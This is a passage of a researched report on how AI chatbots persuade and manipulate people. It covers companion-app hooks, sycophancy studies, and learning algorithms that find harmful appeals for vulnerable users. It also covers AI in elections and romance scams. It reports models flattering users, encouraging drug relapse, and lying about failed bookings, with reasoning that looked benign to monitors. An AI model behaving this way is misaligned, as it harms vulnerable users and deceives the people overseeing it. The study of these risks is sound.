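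The reply that promised one more thing is still the most worrying, because it kept people in the conversation longest without making them more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did. It exploits a weakness that most people share by hinting at something the user doesn't know and offering to reveal it, even if the companion has nothing interesting to add. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to need much of a relationship.

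Guilt may be different, since people rarely feel responsible for a stranger. After talking with the user for fifteen minutes, Jessie claimed to exist only for them. The widower has talked to his companion for months, and its message refers to the goodbye he missed with his wife. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better in long or intimate relationships, which they did not test.

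### Telling people that they are right

A system can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of the user's actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. Newer models may be more or less sycophantic.

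In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves more in the right, by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. In the imagined disputes, the effects were up to twice as large for feeling in the right and nearly three times as large for willingness to repair the relationship.

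People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The effect was the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. It was larger among those who considered the adviser objective, probably because people can easily discount a friend's praise as loyalty but take praise from a seemingly impartial machine as an objective assessment.

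One possible mechanism is that a sycophantic adviser discusses only the user's feelings and ignores the other person, which gives the user less reason to apologise. In a 2025 preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other party to the dispute or consider how that person might see it.

These experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and had no group that received no advice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because the critical chatbot persuaded people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anybody apologised. Even so, the third experiment used real conflicts, which makes it more convincing than one based entirely on imaginary decisions.

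The effects of sycophancy remained after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so it appears to work on many kinds of people. The same tactic can still feel intensely personal to each user. People reveal what they would like to hear when they describe their problems, so a sycophantic system doesn't need a profile of them.

This kind of agreement also appears in ordinary use. Among the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, roughly 1,100, or 0.076 per cent, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and the model rarely invented anything outright. In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and the model declared the suspicion "CONFIRMED". In most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential,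 the distortion grew over time because users asked for reassurance, received it and built further beliefs on it.

The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The true rates may be higher, because someone who ends a relationship on bad advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

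The rates may also be too high, because the raters were Claude models. When human reviewers checked a sample, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings fell within one level of the humans' on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for separating "moderate" from "severe". With events this rare, even a few wrong ratings in every ten thousand would noticeably change the total.

No operator was trying to plant these beliefs. Many of the users asked the model for a verdict, and it gave them one. Users also approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm at an above-average rate, so companies could encourage such conversations if they train models to win approval. An operator who wanted to influence such users would find it easier because they already treat the system's agreement as evidence.

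### Attachment and dependence

People can become attached to chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. To exploit attachment, an operator would have to encourage a person to become attached and then use the bond to change what that person buys or believes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence mainly on the first. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. At the end, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence,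 which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so this result does not show that heavy use causes these problems. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, without either change causing the other. Participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so these changes might be due to the season.

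The randomised comparisons gave less alarming results. People with the expressive voice talked to the chatbot for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for those who typed. But at equal amounts of use, they were less dependent than those who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal subjects were also slightly less dependent than those who talked about anything they liked. The expressive voice led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time may hide part of its effect. Still, these results count against the idea that a warmer voice or more intimate conversation reliably makes people dependent.

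Participants also used ChatGPT for little more than five minutes a day on average, and after the first week their average dependence score was 1.45, near the bottom of the scale. Over 70 per cent had never used a companion app. Results from a month of assigned conversations may apply poorly to people who chose a companion because they were lonely and talk to it every evening.

The evidence about the second step is thinner. In the Claude conversations, users who were strongly attached to the model or treated it as an authority more often showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or taken an action they regretted. Perhaps attached users are easier to influence, but a crisis could also make someone cling to a chatbot and act rashly. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow how a bond developed or tell whether influence came after it.

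Dependence could give an operator power over a user even if it did not make arguments more convincing. Some heavily dependent users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Others dismissed their families or therapists as no help. A person in this position may act on a recommendation because he has stopped consulting anybody else. A profile would also be most useful here, since an operator who knew which friends the person still trusted could discourage him from calling them.

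Barnes's companion bot, which influences its user about as much as a charismatic partner would, depends on both steps. To test this directly, researchers could give one group a warm companion and another a plain assistant for several months, then have both systems recommend the same savings account or newspaper. If the companion's users followed the recommendation more often, a third group, given an equally warm companion with no memory of past conversations, could show whether knowledge of the individual added anything. Fang and colleagues measured how people felt after four weeks with a chatbot, but did not test whether it could then persuade them to do anything.

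## How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

An operator can order a chatbot to manipulate people, as Sabour and colleagues did when they gave theirs points for steering users towards bad choices. But a system can also learn to manipulate people while pursuing an ordinary commercial goal. If it tries different messages, records how people respond, and repeats what worked, it will sometimes exploit a weakness.

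### Learning what works on whom

The simplest method of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, the type of algorithm that trevor described. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. For an app that sells subscriptions, each machine is a message, and the algorithm runs in a loop:

1. It picks a message, usually the one with the highest estimated success rate but now and then another at random.
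2. It records whether the person subscribed.
3. It updates the estimate for that message. If a message has won 5 people out of 100 and the next person subscribes, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.9 per cent.
4. It moves on to the next person.

A plain bandit algorithm finds one message for everybody, while a contextual bandit keeps separate estimates for different kinds of people, using whatever data it has, such as their age, the time of day or the words they type.

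This difference can decide whether the algorithm ends up honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest appeal wins 5 per cent of everyone. A harmful appeal wins 40 per cent of a vulnerable 2 per cent of people, and 3 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 people, the results would be:

| Who gets which appeal | Vulnerable people won | Others won | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
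| Honest appeal to all | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Harmful appeal to all | 800 | 2,940 | 3,740 | 3.74% |
| Harmful appeal to the vulnerable, honest to the rest | 800 | 4,900 | 5,700 | 5.7% |

An operator who has to send everyone the same message does best by being honest. A learning system that personalises its messages does better still by sending the harmful appeal to the vulnerable 2 per cent of recipients. The rest of its messages look harmless, so a manager who glances at a few will probably see polite messages and rising sales.

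The learner would discover this quickly. If it tried the harmful appeal on 10,000 randomly chosen people, about 200 of them would be vulnerable, and about 80 of those would subscribe, compared with about ten for the honest appeal.

It also doesn't need to identify vulnerable people with certainty. With these numbers, the harmful appeal does better than the honest one in any group where more than about 5.4 per cent of people are vulnerable, because each success with a vulnerable person makes up for many failures with others. In a group just above that level, nearly 19 out of 20 people who received the harmful appeal would not be vulnerable. The rough guesses that AI systems can make about personality and mood may therefore be accurate enough.

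The example only holds if a harmful appeal works much better than an honest one on some people. Otherwise, training would not push the learner towards using it.

### Learning over a whole conversation

A bandit scores each message only by its immediate result, so it misses strategies that reduce reward at first but increase it later. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies. The system makes a series of moves and receives rewards along the way or only at the end, and training gives earlier moves credit for later rewards. When the system is a language model, each move is a reply, and training makes replies like those in successful conversations more likely. Because the model processes the conversation so far before writing each reply, it can learn to treat people differently without anyone dividing them into groups.

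Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used reinforcement learning to steer people's choices. The learner needed a huge number of attempts, and people respond too slowly to train it directly. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict human choices, using records of people playing simple games. They trained the learner against this network, then tested it on new volunteers.

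In one game, 157 volunteers chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. The system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. It tended to put rewards on the square it was promoting when people were about to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to find them. People chose the promoted square 70 per cent of the time. In a test of attention with 139 volunteers, the system could only rearrange the rare signals that told people not to press a key. Rearranging them raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

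In a game that tested trust, a volunteer received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass some to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. When the system played the partner and was trained to maximise its own earnings, it learned to return a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing more, and return nothing in the last round. A bandit algorithm that maximised only its earnings in the current round would have kept everything from the start. A version trained to make both players' earnings equal also returned a lot at first, but went on repaying people in proportion to what they had invested.

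Dezfouli, quoted by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments offer limited support for that claim, since people played games for cents and the system controlled rewards and signals rather than words. The researchers had also asked the system to steer people, though nobody told it to build trust and then betray it. They did show that an operator can develop ways to steer people on a model of them, then use those methods on real people.

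However, the model of people has to be accurate. A strategy developed against a standard learning algorithm made that algorithm choose the promoted square 73 per cent of the time, but the same strategy made the model of human choices pick it only 58 per cent of the time.

### When users' approval is the reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a setup closer to a commercial chatbot. It started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

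The chatbot learned different behaviours in different settings. It encouraged users who wanted to relapse into drug use or do something violent, because they approved of encouragement. When users were undecided about a risky step such as starting to smoke, it left out the dangers. It agreed with political opinions however extreme they were. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, it claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one more than three times the chatbot's size, learned them too.

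In the part of the experiment most like the table above, only 2 per cent of the users seeking support approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest approved of sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and to advise everyone else properly. When the researchers kept the same story and changed only the user's character traits, the advice changed too. The background stories of the susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the researchers removed such hints.

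Williams and colleagues also had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, but someone who searched it for signs of malice could easily be reassured.

The experiment's weak point is that the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies. It therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but doesn't measure how many there are. It is hard to believe there are none, given how people respond to sycophancy. The conversations were also very short, with only one or two chatbot replies. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot was no more harmful, so there is still little evidence that this kind of training produces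 slow manipulation over weeks.

Companies have traditionally relied on paid raters to judge a model's replies. Raters make mistakes too, but the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user, by contrast, may tell it about a divorce in the first message. Training on raters is therefore like the case in the table where everyone is sent the same appeal.

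### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Training can make a model less honest without any personalisation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open-weight models write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated people with different life stories commented on both and picked one, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

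The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate against the original (%) | Messages with the fault, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 |
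| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Many of the faults were small. The models had been instructed to be truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

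El and Zou describe this as a consistent trade of honesty for success, which is too strong. Qwen's sales pitches became 40 per cent more likely to misrepresent the product, but that is a rise from nine pitches to about 13 out of 1,024. Its social media posts are much better evidence, because the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated people only by facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, but election disinformation on average did not. Some headline comparisons also mix different runs. The abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

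The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This is close to the simulated win rate, so simulated customers may be a decent guide to real ones, at least for product descriptions. But the result doesn't show that people preferred the trained model's descriptions because of the false parts.

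Because the audience of twenty decided by majority, an appeal that won over only one susceptible person would have lost. Any dishonesty the models picked up therefore had to work on most of the audience.

### Training on real users

Companies already train models on the reactions of real customers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, a model they trained to write advertisements and then tested on Facebook.

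Meta has done something similar with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to a reply, but do so for only about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether a reply would receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot with a reward that combined these predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

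In a live test with at least a million messages for each version, giving hearts a moderate weight raised their number by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. The chatbot became more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, it could also repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which got high scores from the predictor but helped no one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the predictor sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because users rarely reward them.

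A silly sign-off is much less serious than encouraging someone to take drugs. But hearts were common in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, and those are the conversations in which an adviser who never says anything unwelcome could do the most damage.

OpenAI had a more serious failure. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of the user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that memory did so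 generally.

The update passed most of the checks a company would normally rely on. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but managers released it anyway. Because several changes went out together, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, and the company offers only an early assessment. Even so, this is the clearest known case of training on feedback from real users producing harmful behaviour that the developer did not want.

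### How much deliberate training adds

Operators who do want a persuasive model can train for it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with some 56,000 conversations. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, more than 500 times as many. A state or large company could therefore afford to train its system directly on people instead of on a model of them.

Barnes doubted, though, that the opinions people report after a chat make a good reward. They capture only the short-term effect, and people do not always report what they believe. A system trained on them might become good at getting people to express agreement that fades within days. She thought follow-up surveys could help, and that lasting change would become easier to measure once people talked to AI characters regularly. A company that sells subscriptions can measure lasting effects more easily, by counting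 renewals.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to find out which kind of training matters. They took a small Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

- *Conspiracy texts.* The model learned to write like conspiracy websites. The researchers call this misalignment, but the stage had a practical purpose, because the model still refused to write persuasively without it.
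- *Persuasive arguments.* The model learned to imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic.
- *Preference optimisation.* The researchers showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed people's minds more.

Researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions from the model at one of its training stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. All the texts by models were personalised. The model's texts moved opinions by about 0.10 points on the study's scale after the conspiracy stage and 0.18 after the stage with persuasive arguments, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. After preference optimisation the figure was 0.185, which was not a reliable improvement. GPT-4's texts and the neutral texts both moved opinions by about 0.055 points.

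The study therefore suggests that a fairly modest amount of imitation training can make a small model more persuasive. It does not show that misalignment makes a model persuasive. No group read texts from a model trained on persuasive arguments alone, and the planned comparisons did not compare the conspiracy model with the neutral text. The result for preference optimisation is also less informative than it looks. Going by the published averages, preference optimisation could have added up to about 0.06 points without the effect being detected, and the preferred arguments came from the same collection that the model had already imitated. Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly the opposite, since imitation made little difference and choosing replies with a second model helped. Perhaps imitation helped the conspiracy model more because its earlier training on conspiracy websites left it more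 room to improve.

The study was not preregistered, and its effects varied with people's initial opinions. Participants read fixed texts and gave their views immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from the study how training would affect a conversation, let alone a friendship with a companion app.

### What might prevent it

One remedy is to remove harmful conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues had another language model veto such conversations, using several sets of instructions. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. Discouragement is harder for a filter to identify as harmful, since a friend might also ask whether you really want to visit New York in this weather. Han and colleagues at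 Meta tried a light filter on their data about hearts and saw only marginal improvement.

The bandit example shows one reason why filtering can fall short. Suppose a filter catches 80 per cent of harmful messages and the operator discards those conversations. The harmful appeal still works on 40 per cent of the vulnerable people it reaches, so the learner still favours it. Counting every caught message as a failure works better because it lowers the apparent success rate to 8 per cent, but that is still higher than the honest appeal's 5 per cent. The filter would have to catch more than seven out of eight harmful messages before the honest appeal had the higher success rate, and it would also have to catch any other harmful appeal the learner tried next.

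Adding examples of safe behaviour did less. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, the chatbot remained about as willing to encourage users' harmful plans. It scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often missed the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores were no different after training than before.

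Changing the reward seems more promising, because it deals with the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help wherever people come to regret what a system talked them into. In the example, the operator could count only customers who were still happy six months later. But even if every customer won honestly was still happy, the harmful appeal would keep its advantage unless more than seven in eight vulnerable customers regretted subscribing. Many might not regret it, particularly if they had come to depend on the app. Rewarding a system for results months later also rewards slow influence, such as making a user rely on it. Renewals are therefore a particularly bad measure of satisfaction, because dependent users renew.

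Developers can also combine rewards, as Meta did. The moderate weight on hearts reduced helpfulness only slightly, but safety scores fell about equally with both weights. OpenAI's main reward had been limiting sycophancy until the company reduced that reward's influence. A second reward for honesty or safety therefore gives some protection if it measures the right thing and has enough weight.

Some developers restrict what outsiders may train their models to do. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training a model on election material, but they found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

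Barnes recommended in 2021 that developers avoid training on naive customer feedback. Relying instead on paid raters with no history with the model would at least keep it from learning the weaknesses of particular users. But raters cost money and may not share users' tastes, while users' reactions are free and help predict who will come back.

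## Effects and abuse outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and question them again a few minutes later. Outside an experiment, an operator has to reach people who are busy or suspicious, and the effect has to last until they vote, buy or send money.

### How long the effects last

Chatbots' persuasive effect fades, but not completely. In their test of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. They have since followed people for much longer. In September 2026 they contacted everyone who had discussed a British policy with an AI, a debater or a canvasser, and 2,782 of about 4,000 people rated the policies again after five to ten months, with a median of ten.

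Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to give and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

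The small effect that remained after ten months is evidence that participants had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for so long. But its size means that one conversation achieves little in the long run. An operator who wants to change an opinion lastingly would have to keep talking to the target, as a companion app does. A political campaign has an easier task, because it only needs the effect to last until polling day.

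### Chatbots and voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 United States presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated political preferences.

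CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports on a study in which 2,306 Americans took part and a typical conversation with a chatbot lasted about six minutes. When the conversations focused on policy, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of support. A chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement. According to PsyPost, about a third of the shift remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

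Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The effects could be larger with a covert chatbot, because nobody would be on guard. They could also be smaller, because people who agree to argue with a machine about politics may be more open to persuasion than people who would ignore it.

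### Attention, trust and rival messages

Simon accepts these results but thinks other obstacles will limit their importance. He says it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot can write messages for almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that campaigns spend most of the money on reaching voters.

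The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how hard it is to get voters to talk to a chatbot. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News reports that his campaign sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts and started over 35,000 conversations, or slightly more than one per hundred texts.

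The firm also said that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply keep talking for at least an hour. It sells the service, so it has reason to say this, but if it is right, a few voters give a chatbot far more time than they would give an advertisement. They may also reveal a lot. One woman told a Vector chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. Campaigns can read these conversations, so a chatbot can collect profiles of voters even if it doesn't change their minds. One supplier scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate.

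Trust is another obstacle. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people in experiments trust the chatbot by default, while a real canvasser has to keep people from slamming the door. Hackenburg and colleagues say people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, but consider the evidence for this weak so far, because telling people that an AI wrote a message has not made it less persuasive.

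Opponents can use the same tools. If the Harris and Trump chatbots had each reached the same number of the other candidate's supporters, Trump's gain of 2.3 points would have offset more than half of Harris's gain of nearly 4.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, and that Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this. He argues that if the advertisements had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

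This is a weak test. The experiments that worry people involved conversations, not advertisements made with AI. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain for the Republicans. Tadepalli adds that chatbots failed as canvassers because so few voters replied, but the response rate does not show whether those who did reply changed their minds. His argument is stronger against the most dramatic predictions, since an enormous effect on the midterms would have been hard to miss.

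An operator doesn't need to win voters' attention if they start the conversation themselves. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise his race as real. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, to give the chatbots something to draw on. This was harmless and probably helped voters. But a company that runs a popular assistant has much more control over its answers than any candidate does, and users already pay attention to the assistant and often trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

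### What a shift of 0.2 points means

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points. It reaches 5 per cent of voters, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until the election. The average across all voters then moves by:

10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

If the chatbot reaches only 1.7 per cent of voters, as Parsi's did among the people it texted, the average across all voters moves by about 0.07 points. An effect that is impressive in an experiment can therefore be too small for any opinion poll to detect.

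A shift this small can still matter in a very close election, depending on whom the chatbot reaches. A lasting change of four points won't change a committed supporter's vote, but it may change the vote of someone who is nearly undecided. If the chatbot reaches 5,000 of a constituency's 100,000 voters and one in twenty of those it reaches switches sides, the campaign gains 250 votes and its rival loses 250, which changes the margin by 500. That would decide only a few elections. Conversations the night before the vote might keep nearly their full effect, which would move the average by 0.5 points instead of 0.2.

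Averages are also a poor guide to harm because they do not show how it is distributed. On a 100-point scale, the average moves by 0.2 points if everyone shifts by 0.2, which nobody would notice. It moves by the same amount if one person in 500 goes from complete disagreement to complete agreement and the rest do not change.

Averages and random samples can miss severe harm to a few people. If fraudsters take £50,000 from each of 20 people in a town of 100,000 adults, the average loss is £10 per adult. A researcher who picked 1,000 residents at random would probably find none of the victims.

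The obstacles that protect voters as a group protect fraud victims much less. A fraudster can ignore everyone who does not reply, spend weeks earning the trust of those who do, and discourage them from talking to anyone who might warn them.

### Fraud and romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text message and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied the crime syndicates that run these scams, often from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced to work there, but 30 held more senior positions, such as team leader or money launderer.

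Scammers learn most of what they know about a target by asking. One survivor said that workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Scammers look for people who have money and seem lonely or eager to talk, and they quickly drop those who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. They spend weeks or months building trust with the rest, and then a senior specialist takes over and persuades them to invest. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

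Low response rates matter much less to a scammer than to a politician. If a million messages to strangers got the same response rate as Parsi's texts, they would start about 17,000 conversations, and a syndicate could make a lot of money from a few dozen of them.

AI mainly makes scam conversations cheaper. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of staff worked on making contact and building trust, nearly all of it by text and from scripts. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They typically used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the conversation so far. Fewer than 35 per cent described more ambitious experiments, such as having one worker use AI to reply to several victims at once.

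None of the insiders reported a scam in which AI handled all the trust-building, let alone one it carried out from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. They found the 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that scammers routinely use AI to assist their workers, and that full automation was still a prediction when the interviews ended.

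To test whether AI could build trust on its own, the researchers had 22 people chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week. Participants thought both were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made small typing mistakes, waited before replying and sometimes started conversations. Both acquaintances kept the friendship platonic and followed a plan based on real scammers' scripts. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants (about ten people) and the human 18 per cent (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more than the human, and one said that its company was "almost addictive".

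The experiment is too small to show how much better the AI was, and ten other people dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who had neither the experience of real scammers nor the fear that many of them work under. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some participants may simply have preferred. Trying a free app is also much easier than handing over one's savings. But the experiment shows that an AI could pass as an attentive friend for a week, which is much of what the workers in the compounds have to do.

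AI companies have found similar uses on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several case studies of scams, and Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that the accounts behind them posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, among others. Anthropic (2025) describes a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models. These reports are good evidence that criminals use chatbots, but it is hard to tell from them how much extra money the chatbots bring in, because an AI company can see what its customers type but usually not what their victims pay.

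### Covert political influence

Most operators of covert campaigns are states, political groups or the firms they hire. They can post slogans from hundreds of false accounts without profiling anyone, but they need a detailed profile to influence a particular politician or journalist. AI makes both tasks cheaper because it can write in many voices and languages and summarise what a person has said in public.

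The most detailed evidence about profiling comes from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes the company as affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says researchers at Vanderbilt University found the documents. According to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), the researchers say GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Lawfare reports that the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false personas.

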